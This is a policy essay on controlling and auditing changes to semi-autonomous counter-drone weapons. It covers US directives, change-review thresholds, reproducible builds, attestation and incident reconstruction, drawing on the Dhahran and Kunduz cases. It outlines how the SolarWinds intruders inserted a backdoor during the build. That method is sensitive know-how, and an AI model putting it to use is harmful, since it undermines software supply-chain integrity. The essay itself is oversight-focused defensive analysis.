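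American policy already covers some of these duties. The Department of Defense's 2023 Directive 3000.09 requires three senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. A modified version needs new approval at both points if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those of the approved weapon and take it outside what the officials approved. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original directive in 2012, calls this clause "particularly consequential" in *NOTEWORTHY*.

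The battery would not need this senior review. Its operator confirms each target, which makes it semi-autonomous under the directive, and semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. If somebody deleted the confirmation step, so that the guns fired by themselves while the operator watched and could intervene, the battery would become an autonomous weapon. But the directive also exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend a base with people on it against sudden or massed attacks, as long as the targets are equipment. The three officials might therefore never review one of the largest changes anyone could make to the battery. Officials would still have to document why the weapon was exempt, and the ordinary acquisition rules would still apply.

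Other duties in the directive have no such exemption. The services must ensure legal reviews when they modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. Any change after the initial operational tests must go through "appropriate" testing to make sure that critical safety features haven't degraded. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) reads this as covering changes that result from machine learning, so the retrained classifier would need new tests. It is less clear what a threshold edit would require, because the directive's glossary doesn't define "modification" and "appropriate" could mean very little testing. The directive also doesn't require anyone to tell the crew or the battery commander about a particular change. Its closest requirement is a periodic review of training, so that operators and commanders understand the system.

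The directive also requires officials to verify, before fielding the weapon, that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. In urgent cases, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review.

### The June 2026 memorandum and the reports to Congress

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the 2023 directive and ordered a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that this puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. The 90 days ended on 3 September, but no successor seems to have been published by early November. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued an update without releasing it.

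The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can "materially modify" an AI system that US forces depend on without the federal government's knowledge and approval. If the battery's contract included such a clause, the contractor could no longer retrain the classifier unannounced on the grounds that this met a detection requirement. But the parties would still have to agree on what "materially" means, and a programme office's approval would count as the government's knowledge even if the battery commander never heard of the change.

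According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress has three specific rights to information. The Secretary of Defense must notify the defence committees of any change to Directive 3000.09 within 30 days, describing the change and giving the reasons for it. The Secretary must also send them a comprehensive report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons every year through 2029. A law for the 2026 fiscal year adds a requirement to give notice of any waiver issued under the directive. None of these duties would require anyone to tell a committee about version 42, and the battery might not appear in the annual report either, given its exemptions. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a Senate bill for 2027 that would go further.

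The duty to notify Congress of changes also depends on which document the Pentagon edits. Bloomberg News reported in June 2026 that the Pentagon had revised its joint targeting doctrine in April without public disclosure. The doctrine sets out the official procedures for deciding what US forces fire at. It is unclassified, but the newest publicly available edition dates from 2018. A new chapter on the future of targeting describes a shift from systems in which a human starts each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and adds that the speed of war may require fully autonomous systems. The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI output, and an appendix keeps commanders responsible for following the rules of engagement. A Joint Staff spokesperson called the revisions "significant", and a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop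 for critical operational decisions.

If the Pentagon had put that shift into Directive 3000.09, the committees would have been entitled to a notice with reasons within 30 days. That requirement doesn't mention targeting doctrine. Armed forces have good reason to keep some doctrine from their enemies, but less reason to withhold an unclassified document whose earlier editions they let the public read.

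### The counter-drone memorandum

Counter-drone weapons like the battery fall under a newer instruction that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026. According to ExecutiveGov, it bars the services from repeating a system's safety review for the same use unless a material change brings new risk. Lawyers should finish weapon reviews within 10 days of receiving the information they need. Approvers must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. They must also use clearances that another service or agency has already given. When tests indicate low or manageable risk, approvers are to issue interim or time-limited approvals.

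The department's own release, reposted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, words the bar more fully as "the same system, configuration and use case". Whether the bar applies to version 42 depends on what "configuration" means. If it covers thresholds and rule order, version 42 counts as new and the bar doesn't apply. If it means the hardware and the contractor's software release, safety reviewers may look again only if a material change creates a new risk, and the technician doesn't know about the swap. The replay result, with two medical helicopters newly on the screen, would settle the matter if somebody ran the replay before deciding that no review was due.

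Reusing clearances has a similar weakness. At a base without a medical corridor, putting the confirmation rule first is harmless, and a safety office there could clear version 42 with good reason. The battery would then receive a properly approved file that nobody had tested against helicopters. A clearance should therefore list the local facts it relies on, so that the next base can check them.

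Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, and neither account mentions a similar duty for approvals. An official who doubted version 42 would therefore do more paperwork to refuse it than to accept it. Hegseth has a serious reason for favoring approval, since drones that get through also kill people, and the memorandum does not change the rules on operational use. Requiring a signed reason for approvals as well would add little work.

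The memorandum changed within six weeks. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that a new version dated 5 November has a footnote identifying the page and paragraphs from which the Pentagon removed references to a particular deputy general counsel. The new version also now sends completed legal reviews through the task force's legal adviser. As Vincent describes it, the footnote does not mention this change, so a lawyer who read only the footnote could send her next review to the wrong office. Even so, a dated correction that shows where the text changed is better than replacing the text without notice.

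### Sorting changes by importance

Words such as "material" and "substantially" leave someone to judge which edits go to the lawyer. Four simple methods of sorting can be tried on edits from the battery. A force could sort by the kind of item, sending the lawyer changes to rules, thresholds and models but not to labels or reference data. It could sort by direction, sending her only edits that lower a threshold or remove a prohibition. The other two methods are change-impact analysis and the replay test.

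| Edit | By kind of item | By direction | By change-impact analysis | By replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold from 0.90 to 0.85 | Review | Review | Review | Review |
| Corridor rule moves when somebody saves a spelling correction | Missed | Missed | Review | Review |
| Retrained classifier, same rule file | Review | Missed | Missed | Review |
| Wrong digit in a corridor coordinate | Missed | Missed | Missed | Review if a recorded aircraft crossed the affected strip |

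Change-impact analysis misses the coordinate because it takes "in the corridor" as a given condition and doesn't check where the corridor is. Replay does best here, but its result depends on what flew past in April. A sensible rule would send a change to the lawyer if either computation finds a newly permitted engagement, and have a person compare every new coordinate with the order on a map.

US nuclear regulation provides a detailed alternative. Under 10 CFR 50.59, the operator of a nuclear plant may change the plant as its safety report describes it without asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) first, unless the change alters the plant's technical specifications or meets any of eight criteria. Most of the criteria concern consequences, such as more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident that the report already evaluates, or the possibility of a different type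 of accident. Another covers departures from the report's methods of calculation. The operator keeps a written evaluation of each change, explaining why the change didn't need permission, and sends the NRC a summary at least every two years.

For version 42, it is useful to check, as the rule requires, whether the change makes the guns more than minimally likelier to engage a protected aircraft and whether it allows a type of engagement that nobody has evaluated. The swap does allow a new type, because earlier reviews assumed that the guns never fire into the corridor. The criterion on methods is also worth copying. If engineers replace the April recordings with easier ones, every later change will look safer, so a new test set should need approval too.

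The weakness of this rule is that operators judge their own changes. Southern California Edison used it to replace the steam generators at its San Onofre plant without a licence amendment. In January 2012 a tube in one of the new generators leaked after less than a year in service, and inspectors found unusual wear in many others. Edison closed the plant for good in 2013. The NRC's inspector general later criticised the agency for missing shortcomings in Edison's evaluation when it inspected the work. A battery under nightly attack has at least as much reason as a power company to call its change minor, so someone outside the battery should set the criteria and check a sample of the answers.

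### Small edits that add up

Suppose a force sends a change to the lawyer only if it newly permits more than five of the 10,000 recorded tracks. Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.85 in one step newly permits 22, so she sees the change. A technician who lowers it by 0.01 a week reaches 0.85 in five steps that newly permit, say, 4, 5, 4, 5 and 4 tracks, and the lawyer sees none of those changes. Five technicians who each made one reasonable adjustment after a bad night would produce the same result without planning it.

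The remedy is to measure each change from the last configuration that the lawyer approved, instead of from the previous one. The total then reaches 9 in the second week, and the change goes to her. Sending her every change that newly permits engaging a crewed aircraft, however small the count, would be a second, slower safeguard, because the light plane at 0.86 first appears in week four. For the weapons it covers, Directive 3000.09 likewise compares a modified weapon with the one that officials approved.

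Even a careful system can let small changes add up if it measures each one against the current value instead of the original. Industry guidance endorsed by the NRC treats an increase in a calculated radiation dose as minimal if it uses up no more than a tenth of the gap between the present value and the regulatory limit. If each change uses a full tenth of the remaining gap, the dose never reaches the limit, but after seven changes only 0.9^7, or about 48 per cent, of the original gap is left. The operator would have used more than half of its safety margin without asking permission.

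### Thirty changes a day

If the battery makes 30 changes a day and the lawyer spends 10 minutes on each, she needs five hours. She also has other work, including advising on actual attacks, and a change that arrives at three in the morning waits until she wakes. If sorting leaves her with three changes, she needs half an hour. She could even spend 30 minutes on each of the three and finish in 90 minutes.

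The drawback is that 27 changes a day, or nearly 10,000 a year, go ahead without her. If the sorting wrongly passes one harmful change in a thousand, about ten a year reach the guns. If she checks a random two of the 27 each day, she will see about 730 in a year and have only about an even chance of finding a single harmful one. The sample is still worth taking because it would expose a sorting rule that fails often, but a force needs another way to measure rare failures.

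Some changes are too urgent to wait for a lawyer's approval. When drones are getting through at night, the battery commander should be able to lower the threshold at once, within a range that testers have already approved, and notify the legal adviser, headquarters and allied units as he does it. The change should end after a fixed time, perhaps 12 hours, unless the commander and the legal adviser confirm it. A second renewal should need consent from headquarters, so that an emergency change doesn't become permanent. The crew also needs a warning half an hour before the change ends, because drones would vanish from the screen if the threshold went back up during a raid.

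### Consent in advance

Most emergencies at an air base are foreseeable, so people can deliberate before they happen. Kate Devitt's *Meaningful Human Command* (2023) proposes this for autonomous weapons that act too fast, or for too long, for people to supervise attentively. Her model is the advance care directive, in which patients decide while they are well how doctors should treat them if they can no longer decide. In the military version, the advance control driver, commanders decide and authorise the weapon's actions for a future situation before they deploy it.

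For the battery, the commander and the legal adviser might approve three profiles in a quiet week. The normal profile would use 0.90, the raid profile 0.85 with a camera check, and the profile for refugee flights 0.95. All three would put the corridor rule first. On the night, the commander could pick a profile without waking the legal adviser, because she has already seen its replay results. This would remove many of the thirty daily changes and many of the emergency changes at night.

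The medical comparison has limits. A patient consents to risks to her own body, whereas the commander and the lawyer accept risks on behalf of people in passing aircraft, so the conditions for switching profiles matter more. An inspector can later check whether "drones have penetrated the zone within the past hour", but "when the threat is high" depends on someone's judgement at the time. A profile can also go out of date. If the contractor retrains the classifier, the raid profile still contains the number 0.85, but the system no longer behaves as it did when the lawyer approved it, so the approval should lapse until engineers repeat the replay.

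Ronald Arkin, a roboticist, included a similar function in the architecture for lethal robots that he published in 2007. Before a mission, his "responsibility advisor" informs operators and commanders of their responsibilities and requires them to accept these explicitly. It also informs them of changes to the system's configuration, especially to the constraints on its use of force. This is probably the closest published forerunner of the crew notice, although Arkin designed it to make people accept responsibility as well as to inform them. Combining the two is risky for the crew, because an operator who clicks "accept" on a change that she has no time to study and no power to refuse takes on responsibility for the engineers' decision. The crew's acknowledgement should mean only that they have read the message.

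### A drill with planted edits

A force can plant harmful changes to test whether its reviewers catch them. An exercise team writes the changes, signs them with a test key that the live guns reject, and submits them for review among the real ones. Someone outside the battery keeps a sealed list of the planted changes, so that nobody mistakes the drill for an attack or forgets to remove one afterwards. A planted change counts as caught if a reviewer questions it before it would have taken effect. The team can also test notification by telephoning the operator on watch at three in the morning and asking what changed that day.

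If the reviewers catch 59 planted edits out of 59, the force can say with 95 per cent confidence that they miss fewer than 5 per cent. Reviewers who missed exactly 5 per cent would catch all 59 with a probability of 0.95^59, or about 4.8 per cent. Fifty-nine is the minimum because with 58 the probability is just over 5 per cent. If the reviewers miss one edit, the force needs 92 catches out of 93 to make the same claim. At one planted edit a day, the drill takes about two months if the reviewers miss none.

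The claim holds only for edits like those in the drill. If all 59 are mistyped thresholds, the result doesn't apply to rules that are reordered when somebody saves a file. Dividing the edits among malicious changes, shortcuts, typing errors and side effects gives about 15 of each, and catching all 15 of one kind shows only that the miss rate for that kind is below about 18 per cent. A force that wants the 5 per cent figure for each kind needs 59 edits of each, or 236 in total.

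Planting too many edits also makes reviewers seem more vigilant than they normally are. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that volunteers searching images for a target missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. People search less carefully when they rarely find anything, so a lawyer who expects a planted edit every day may review better during the drill than in the months after it. Airport security services address this by projecting fictitious weapons into X-ray images of real luggage all year round, and a force could similarly plant a few edits every month indefinitely.

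### Consent, notice and access by type of change

The table summarizes these arguments for a battery like the one in the example. The last row describes an existing American duty. The others are proposals, which a force with fewer lawyers or more allies would adjust. "Signers" are the battery commander, the legal adviser and the configuration manager, who hold the keys to the guns.

| Type of change | Consents beforehand | Learns at once | Can look it up |
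|---|---|---|---|
| Label or comment, with no effect in the analysis or the replay | Two signers | Nobody | Everyone with access to the log |
| Data refresh within approved limits | Commander and legal adviser, once, for the feed | Nobody, unless the software rejects a refresh | Headquarters, testers |
| Tighter rule for a short time | Any one signer | Crew, other signers, headquarters | Testers, allied units |
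| Change that newly permits an engagement | Commander and legal adviser; headquarters too if it retained the rule | Crew, allied units in the area | Headquarters, testers, inspectors |
| Switch to a profile approved in advance | Commander, under the legal adviser's earlier opinion | Crew, allied units in the area | Legal adviser, headquarters |
| Emergency loosening within the tested range | Commander alone, for up to 12 hours | Crew, legal adviser, headquarters, allied units in the area | Testers, inspectors |
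| Retrained classifier or new software release | Testers, legal adviser, commander | Crew, headquarters, other units with the same software | Weapons reviewers, allied units (effects only) |
| New kind of target, or removal of the operator's confirmation | Headquarters, weapons reviewers, and the senior officials where Directive 3000.09 requires them | Crew, allied units, legislators' defence committees | Inspectors |
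| Change to Directive 3000.09 itself | Pentagon leadership | Defence committees of Congress, within 30 days | The public, if the Pentagon releases the text |

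## Checking which version each weapon is running

A change log can be complete, signed and witnessed while none of the guns in the battery runs the latest approved version. Suppose the engineers correct version 42 as the legal adviser asked, putting the corridor rule back in first place. The signers approve the result as version 43, and the log records it accurately. But version 43 needs a camera driver that the guns lack, so a start-up test fails and the installer restores version 41 on all four without alerting anyone. The crew has read a notice saying that objects scoring 0.85 will appear on the screen, but they don't appear because the guns are running version 41.

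### From approval to activation

After approval, a build server turns the files into a package that the guns can run. It compiles the source code, adds the classifier and converts the coordinates into the guns' own format. The server might take files from the wrong branch, or somebody might have tampered with it.

During distribution, a network or courier carries the package to each gun, and the package can arrive late or not at all. Loading writes it to the gun's storage. A gun may contain several computers, and a technician can update the one that drives the screen but miss the one that applies the rules. At activation, the gun starts to apply the new version, which often requires a restart. A crew expecting a raid has good reason to delay activation, and until it happens the gun stores version 43 but still applies version 41.

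For each gun, the record should give separate times for release, receipt, loading and activation, because "installed" could describe any of the last three.

### A build that did not match its source

The American company SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that monitors computer networks. *SUNSPOT*, an analysis by the security firm CrowdStrike, describes a tool that intruders used to put a back door into Orion during the build, in an attack disclosed in December 2020. The tool waited for Orion to be compiled, then replaced one source file with a version containing the back door, according to the key points that Schneier (2021) reprinted in *Injecting a Backdoor into SolarWinds Orion*. It also had safeguards to keep the build from failing, because a failure might have alerted the developers. When compilation ended, it restored the original file, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

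After the SolarWinds attack, a reviewer who checked the stored source code would have found nothing wrong. SolarWinds signed the compromised product and sent it out as an ordinary update. The company estimated that nearly 18,000 customers received it, according to *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector Response*, published by GAO, the agency that audits the US government for Congress. The intruders were mainly after secrets, but the same method could change a threshold from 0.85 to 0.60 after approval, and neither the change log nor the signature would reveal it.

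A *reproducible build* produces bit-for-bit identical output whenever anyone repeats it with the same source and tools. The contractor and the force's own engineers could each build version 43 and compare hashes. Malware like Sunspot, which tampers with software during the build, would make the hashes differ if it were only on the contractor's server. Matching hashes show that the package came from the approved source, unless one intruder controls both servers or both use the same tampered compiler. They don't show that the source is harmless. The two build machines must be independent, but the check doesn't depend on the gun's hardware.

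The main drawback of reproducible builds is the engineering time they take. Builds differ for trivial reasons, such as a time stamp inside a file, and engineers have to remove each source of difference and keep the old compilers. Training a classifier is harder to repeat exactly, because processors working in parallel may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. It is more practical to treat the trained classifier as an input with its own hash and reproduce only the packaging. This doesn't check the training, so the replay test is still necessary.

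A *signed build record* requires fewer resources. The build server lists the hashes of the source files, the tools and the finished package in a few kilobytes, then signs the list. An investigator can use it to trace a package back to its source. But the record is only as reliable as the server. If SolarWinds' server had hashed the source before compilation, the record would have listed the clean file's hash alongside the infected package's. Hashing each file as the compiler reads it would close that particular gap, and using a fresh, isolated machine for every build would make it harder for an intruder to keep access.

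### Dhahran, 1991

On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot air-defence battery covering the area did not fire. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the failure to how the battery's computer handled time.

The radar predicts where a missile will be next and processes only that area, called the range gate. The prediction needs the time, which the computer counted in tenths of a second from its last restart. Converting the count for the calculation lost a little precision, and the loss grew with the count. After one hour the range gate was about 7 metres off, after 20 hours 137 metres, and after 100 hours 687 metres. Beyond about 20 hours the target lay outside the gate, and this battery had been running for more than 100 hours.

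The Patriot Project Office in Alabama received Israeli data on the problem on 11 February and released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February it warned users about "very long run times" without saying how many hours that meant. GAO dates the software's arrival in Dhahran to 26 February, the day after the attack, and attributes the delay to arranging transport in wartime. The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), based on Army documents that the Associated Press obtained, reports that the tape reached Saudi Arabia on 24 February and was loaded into the battery's computer only after the attack. Both accounts could be right if the tape spent two days in transit inside the country, but an investigator could not tell from a log with a single "delivered" field.

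For the nine days before the attack, a release log in Alabama could correctly have listed the corrected software as the current version while the battery was still running the old one. Even without the corrected software, a message saying "restart every eight hours" would probably have kept the battery working, since restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero. Army officials didn't think more detailed guidance was necessary because they assumed that nobody ran a battery for that long.

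Updating a weapon also leaves a gap in the defence. The Army modified the Patriot software six times during the conflict, and each modification shut a battery down for at least one to two hours. Six batteries protected Dhahran's airfields and seaports, so commanders could in principle have updated them in turn. Where there is only one battery, this isn't possible, and its crew may be right to wait until morning to update.

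### Kunduz, 2015

Reference data can also fail to reach a weapon. On 3 October 2015, the crew of an AC-130, a US ground-attack aircraft, attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, after mistaking it for a Taliban-held building about 400 metres away. US Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* gives the investigators' count of at least 30 dead and MSF's later figure of 42.

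The Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz had been on the U.S. military's no-strike list, a database of protected sites, since October 2014. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016) found that the aircraft left 69 minutes early to help troops on the ground. It had no charts of protected sites, and its guidance systems lacked no-strike data for Kunduz. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Lessons Learned Vignette*, a training presentation about the attack, calls a take-off with so little information "not unusual", because crews normally receive the rest electronically during the flight.

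At 18:47 a staff officer emailed an update showing the hospital. It had not arrived when the aircraft's data link failed at 21:09, and headquarters neither checked that the crew had it nor tried to pass the information by radio. Investigators later found a time stamp dating its receipt to 4 October, the day after the attack. From 01:00 to 02:07 the crew knew the coordinates of the building they were watching, but the headquarters with access to the list did not. The crew radioed the coordinates less than a minute before opening fire, and nobody acknowledged them. At 02:33 an officer confirmed that the target was the hospital, but the firing continued for several more minutes.

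The missing no-strike list was one of many failures. Investigators also found that the crew had seen no hostile act and that the attack broke the rules of engagement. Lawyers had reviewed the approved plan, but it hadn't taken the list into account either. Since then, according to CENTCOM (2016), aircraft have carried the no-strike database from take-off. This is sensible, but a preloaded list can become outdated during the flight. The crew needs to see the list's date, and each later update needs a receipt containing a hash that the aircraft's computer calculated from the stored file. At Kunduz, such a receipt would have been missing for more than two hours before the link failed.

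### Checks on the gun

The signature check at loading proves that the package is the one the signers approved, as long as nobody has replaced the public keys on the gun or the program that does the checking. It takes seconds, even with a 500-megabyte classifier, but somebody has to keep the keys on every gun up to date. It would not have stopped the SolarWinds attack, because the signature on the infected product was genuine.

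Old versions also pass the signature check, since their signatures remain valid. An intruder, or a technician with an old memory stick, could therefore reload version 41 after the signers have withdrawn it. Some computers prevent this with a hardware counter that only goes up, and they refuse to load any version numbered below it. The counter would also block a legitimate return to version 41, so the signers would have to approve the old contents again under a new number.

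*Measured start-up* records what the gun loaded. When the gun starts, a small program that nobody can alter hashes the next program before running it, that program hashes the one after it, and so on through the rule file, the thresholds and the classifier. A security chip combines each new hash with the value it already holds, as in a hash chain, and software can't reset that value without a restart. In *remote attestation*, headquarters sends the gun a random number, and the chip signs that number together with the stored value, using a key that never leaves the chip. Headquarters compares the value with the one it expects for version 43. The random number prevents anyone from replaying an earlier correct answer.

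A valid answer shows what the gun loaded when it last started. If a technician then changes the threshold in the running gun's memory, the chip will still report version 43. Engineers can narrow this gap by hashing the settings in memory every few seconds and adding any change to the chip's record.

Attestation assumes that the first program is sound, that nobody has extracted the chip's key, and that the responding chip is in the gun being checked. Many older weapons have no such chip, and fitting one requires new hardware and new safety tests. Headquarters must also maintain a list of expected values, with at least 12 for three hardware models and four permitted versions. Even a harmless firmware repair makes a gun fail the check until somebody updates the list. Answering by radio can also reveal a gun's position, so a force might run the check by cable before deployment and again whenever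 the crew restarts the gun.

A force also has to decide in advance what happens when a check fails. If the weapon shuts down automatically, anyone who can cause a mismatch can disarm it. It would usually be better to raise an alarm and switch the weapon to a more cautious set of rules.

### A version stamp on every engagement record

Attestation shows what the gun was running at start-up, but investigators will need to know what it was running at a particular second. Every engagement record should therefore include a hash of the configuration the gun was applying when it made the decision. At 32 bytes each, the hashes for 10,000 records take up 320 kilobytes. The software has to calculate the hash from what is in memory, because a hash copied from a label repeats any mistake on the label. Hashing a small rule file for every record takes a tiny fraction of a second. A 500-megabyte classifier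 takes much longer, so the software can hash it on loading and at intervals instead. The hash is only as trustworthy as the software that writes it, which is a reason to use it together with attestation.

One version stamp per mission is not enough. The test aircraft in the Lieber Institute article changed autonomy programs in mid-flight and would have needed at least three stamps.

The Patriot had no built-in recorder. Portable ones existed, but US commanders didn't use them because they feared the recorders would shut the system down. Israeli commanders did use them, and GAO credits their recordings with revealing the drift. According to The Seattle Times, Army investigators thought the software error was the most likely reason the battery failed to fire, but concluded that nobody would ever know for certain. A version stamp alone wouldn't have exposed that error, because the software was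 the same in the first hour as in the hundredth. The record also needs the time since the last restart and any other value that changes while the system runs and affects the result.

### A fleet of 120 launchers

Another force, with its own version numbers, has 120 launchers. At 06:00 headquarters orders them all to change from version 41 to version 42. By 08:00, 112 report version 42, 6 report version 41 and 2 have not answered.

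The commander can accurately say that version 42 has been the ordered version since 06:00, but not that the whole fleet is running it. An accurate statement about the fleet would be: "Between 06:00 and 08:00, 112 of 120 launchers reported version 42 and six reported version 41. The other two did not report, so we don't know what they are running." Those two may well be running version 41 or 42, but a technician could have loaded something else, or the enemy could have captured them.

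The reliability of the figure of 112 depends on who or what produced it. If each launcher attested, the commander can say that 112 launchers had loaded version 42 when they last started. If crews read the number off a screen, some of the 112 may be wrong, and he should have a few inspected by hand. If five are wrong, inspecting 10 launchers at random gives only about a 38 per cent chance of finding at least one of them, and inspecting 30 gives about an 80 per cent chance.

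What to do about the other eight depends on what version 42 changed.

| Change in version 42 | The six on version 41 | The two that don't answer |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a new field hospital to the no-fire areas | Restrict: crews block that sector by hand. Stop any launcher near the hospital that can't do this | Send someone in person. Until then, assume they could fire into the sector, and warn the hospital and friendly aircraft |
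| Lets the operator see objects with a lower score | Accept for now: they may miss more drones, but they endanger nobody new | Accept, and tell neighbouring units about the possible gap |
| Corrects a fault that grows with running time | Restrict: restart at a stated interval until the update | Pass the interval by voice radio or courier |
| Changes only labels | Accept | Find out why they are silent |

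The six launchers are only 5 per cent of the fleet, but if they all stand at the same air base, stopping them all at once leaves the base with no defence. Updating them one at a time, at 90 minutes each, leaves the base with five launchers for nine hours. The commander has to weigh that danger against the danger of the old rule, and he should record his choice with a deadline, because a decision to "accept for now" could otherwise last for months.

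A force could avoid some of these decisions by having a launcher fall back to cautious rules if it hasn't confirmed its version for, say, 24 hours. But an enemy who jams the network for a day would then weaken every launcher he cuts off. For air defence the period probably needs to be longer, and the fallback should still let crews fire at objects they have identified on their own.

### Permissions that return during operation

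Some settings change without any new version. A drone might be allowed to attack inside an approved area while its radio link works, but only to track targets when the link drops. The file and its hash stay the same. In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the independent researcher Burak Oktenli calls the set of actions that software may take without fresh human input its "permission state". He argues that designers have thought more about taking permissions away than about giving them back, and proposes that permissions "contract immediately, but recover deliberately". Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon that can't complete an engagement within its limits should end it or ask the operator before continuing.

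If a weapon regains permission to attack with the first good radio message, an enemy can control when that happens. A jammer that transmits for 15 seconds, pauses for 5 and repeats would let the weapon regain permission 180 times an hour. If recovery takes 30 seconds of unbroken contact, the weapon never regains permission during this jamming. But the delay also applies when the link really has recovered, and an attacking drone flying at 40 metres a second covers 1,200 metres in that time. Oktenli therefore wants a separate recovery rule for each weapon and mission, and expects a short-range defence under heavy attack to need a different rule from a munition operating near civilians.

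He also considers the objection that an enemy could jam continuously and create a safe area. He proposes withdrawing only the permissions that depend on the lost evidence, so that the weapon can still navigate, track and relay data. This works well for a reconnaissance drone but less well for a gun, because tracking an enemy drone doesn't stop it. He also suggests keeping some kinds of target eligible if several independent sensors on the weapon agree, which is more useful for air defence.

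Oktenli would also tie a recovered permission to the evidence that justified it, including the model version and the rules in force. If a new classifier arrives when the link returns, a permission based on the old classifier's scores should lapse. Likewise, when the two silent launchers reconnect, they should report their version and either load version 42 or receive a specific exception before they regain any permission that depends on headquarters.

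According to Oktenli, Pentagon test procedures already call for trials under electronic attack and in degraded states, but they don't explicitly require testers to measure the permission state over time. Recording it would be easy, since each change of state needs only a time, a cause and the configuration hash. At 200 bytes an entry, 180 losses and 180 recoveries an hour would take up 72 kilobytes. The engagement record should give the permission state beside the version stamp. Otherwise, a shot fired two seconds after the link returned would look the same as one fired after an hour of steady contact.

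## Reconstructing the rules in force after an incident

Suppose the battery fires on a light aircraft and kills the pilot. Investigators need to find out which configuration the gun was applying, how that configuration handled the aircraft, and whether the previous version would have done the same. They should secure the evidence, copy and hash it, align the clocks, establish the version on each gun, rebuild that version, replay the event under it and then under the previous version, and state what remains doubtful. They need to follow this order because an early mistake can permanently destroy evidence.

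### Securing and copying the evidence

After a wrong shot, a crew will probably want to restart the gun, reload its software or install the latest update. Restarting wipes the running memory, including any threshold changed by hand, and resets the running time, which caused the failure at Dhahran. An update overwrites files, and correcting the gun's clock erases the only direct evidence of its error. The first order should therefore forbid all four actions. It should also go to headquarters and the contractor, whose servers may delete old logs or send out updates automatically.

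Because the battery may still be under attack, investigators can start with the gun that fired while the other three cover the base. They can copy that gun's memory, swap in a spare drive and return it to service. If the commander can't spare even one gun, he should defend the base and write down what evidence he gave up.

Investigators copy the data that would be lost soonest first, starting with memory, then sensor recordings, then logs and stored files. A gun that records 10 megabytes a second fills a 2-terabyte drive in a little over two days and then starts to overwrite the recording of the shot. Copying one day's recordings, 864 gigabytes, takes 72 minutes at 200 megabytes a second.

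Someone from outside the battery should make the copies while a crew member watches. They hash each copy, both sign the list of hashes, and send the list to a party outside the chain of command, such as one that already holds checkpoints of the log. Analysts then work only on duplicates. Investigators should also take the crew's statements before the crew sees the recordings, so that they can compare what the crew remembers with the data.

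### Aligning the clocks

The battery's log records the shot at 14:03:20, but the battery's clock was running 95 seconds fast, so the gun fired at 14:01:45. The server that distributes configurations recorded the loading of version 42, which had a lower threshold, at 14:02:30. If the server's clock was accurate, the gun fired 45 seconds before it received the looser rule, not 50 seconds after, as the uncorrected times suggest.

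| Event | Logged time | Clock error | Corrected time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot | 14:03:20, battery clock | 95 seconds fast | 14:01:45 |
| Loading of version 42 | 14:02:30, server clock | None found | 14:02:30 |

The gun therefore fired 45 seconds before version 42 arrived, while it was still running version 41.

Investigators could measure the clock error by comparing the battery's clock with a reliable one when they arrive, but only if the battery's clock hasn't been reset or drifted much since the shot. An event that both sides recorded at about the same time is a safer reference. If headquarters broadcast a log checkpoint at 14:00:00 and the battery logged its arrival at 14:01:35, the battery's clock was 95 seconds fast, ignoring the short transmission time. By that clock, the shot came 105 seconds after the broadcast.

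The order of events would change only if the battery's clock had been less than 50 seconds fast. If investigators know each clock's error to within 2 seconds, the events are still at least 41 seconds apart. If the corrected gap were only 3 seconds, they would have to report that they can't tell which event came first.

The logged score is a further check on which version was in force. If the aircraft was outside the medical corridor and scored 0.93, both versions would have offered it to the operator, so the lower threshold made no difference. If it scored 0.87, version 41 would have held fire, and the investigators would have to question their clock correction or look for an unlogged edit.

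A version stamp on the engagement record would have made this reconstruction unnecessary. The hash a93d…5f20 beside the shot would have identified version 41 even if the clock was wrong. A single numbered log on the gun, recording both shots and loadings, would also have shown the order, because the entry for the shot would come before the entry for version 42.

### Establishing and rebuilding the version

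Investigators have to establish the rule version for each gun separately, since one may have missed an update. The best evidence is a stamp that the gun computed from its memory, followed by attestation, then the loading records, then what the crew remembers seeing on the screen. If these sources disagree, the report should record the disagreement, because it may be the only trace of a failed update.

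Engineers then rebuild version 41 from the log, using the stored classifier and the compilers of the time, and compare its hash with the stamp. A mismatch suggests the gun was running something the log doesn't contain, or that the rebuild is faulty. In either case they should work from the copy they took from the gun. They also need to know the conditions that no version number covers, such as temporary overrides, the state of the radio link, the time since the last restart and the list of friendly aircraft at that second.

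Other units may be running the same version. In his chapter on auditable policies in *Autonomous Systems*, edited by Williams and Scharre (2015), Thomas Keeley stresses that mass-produced machines with the same policy will repeat the same mistake in similar situations, whereas people make individual mistakes. He therefore wants almost immediate analysis, so that forces can take the other machines offline if the fault is systemic. The battery's investigators should warn other users of version 41 as soon as they suspect a systemic fault, without waiting for the replays.

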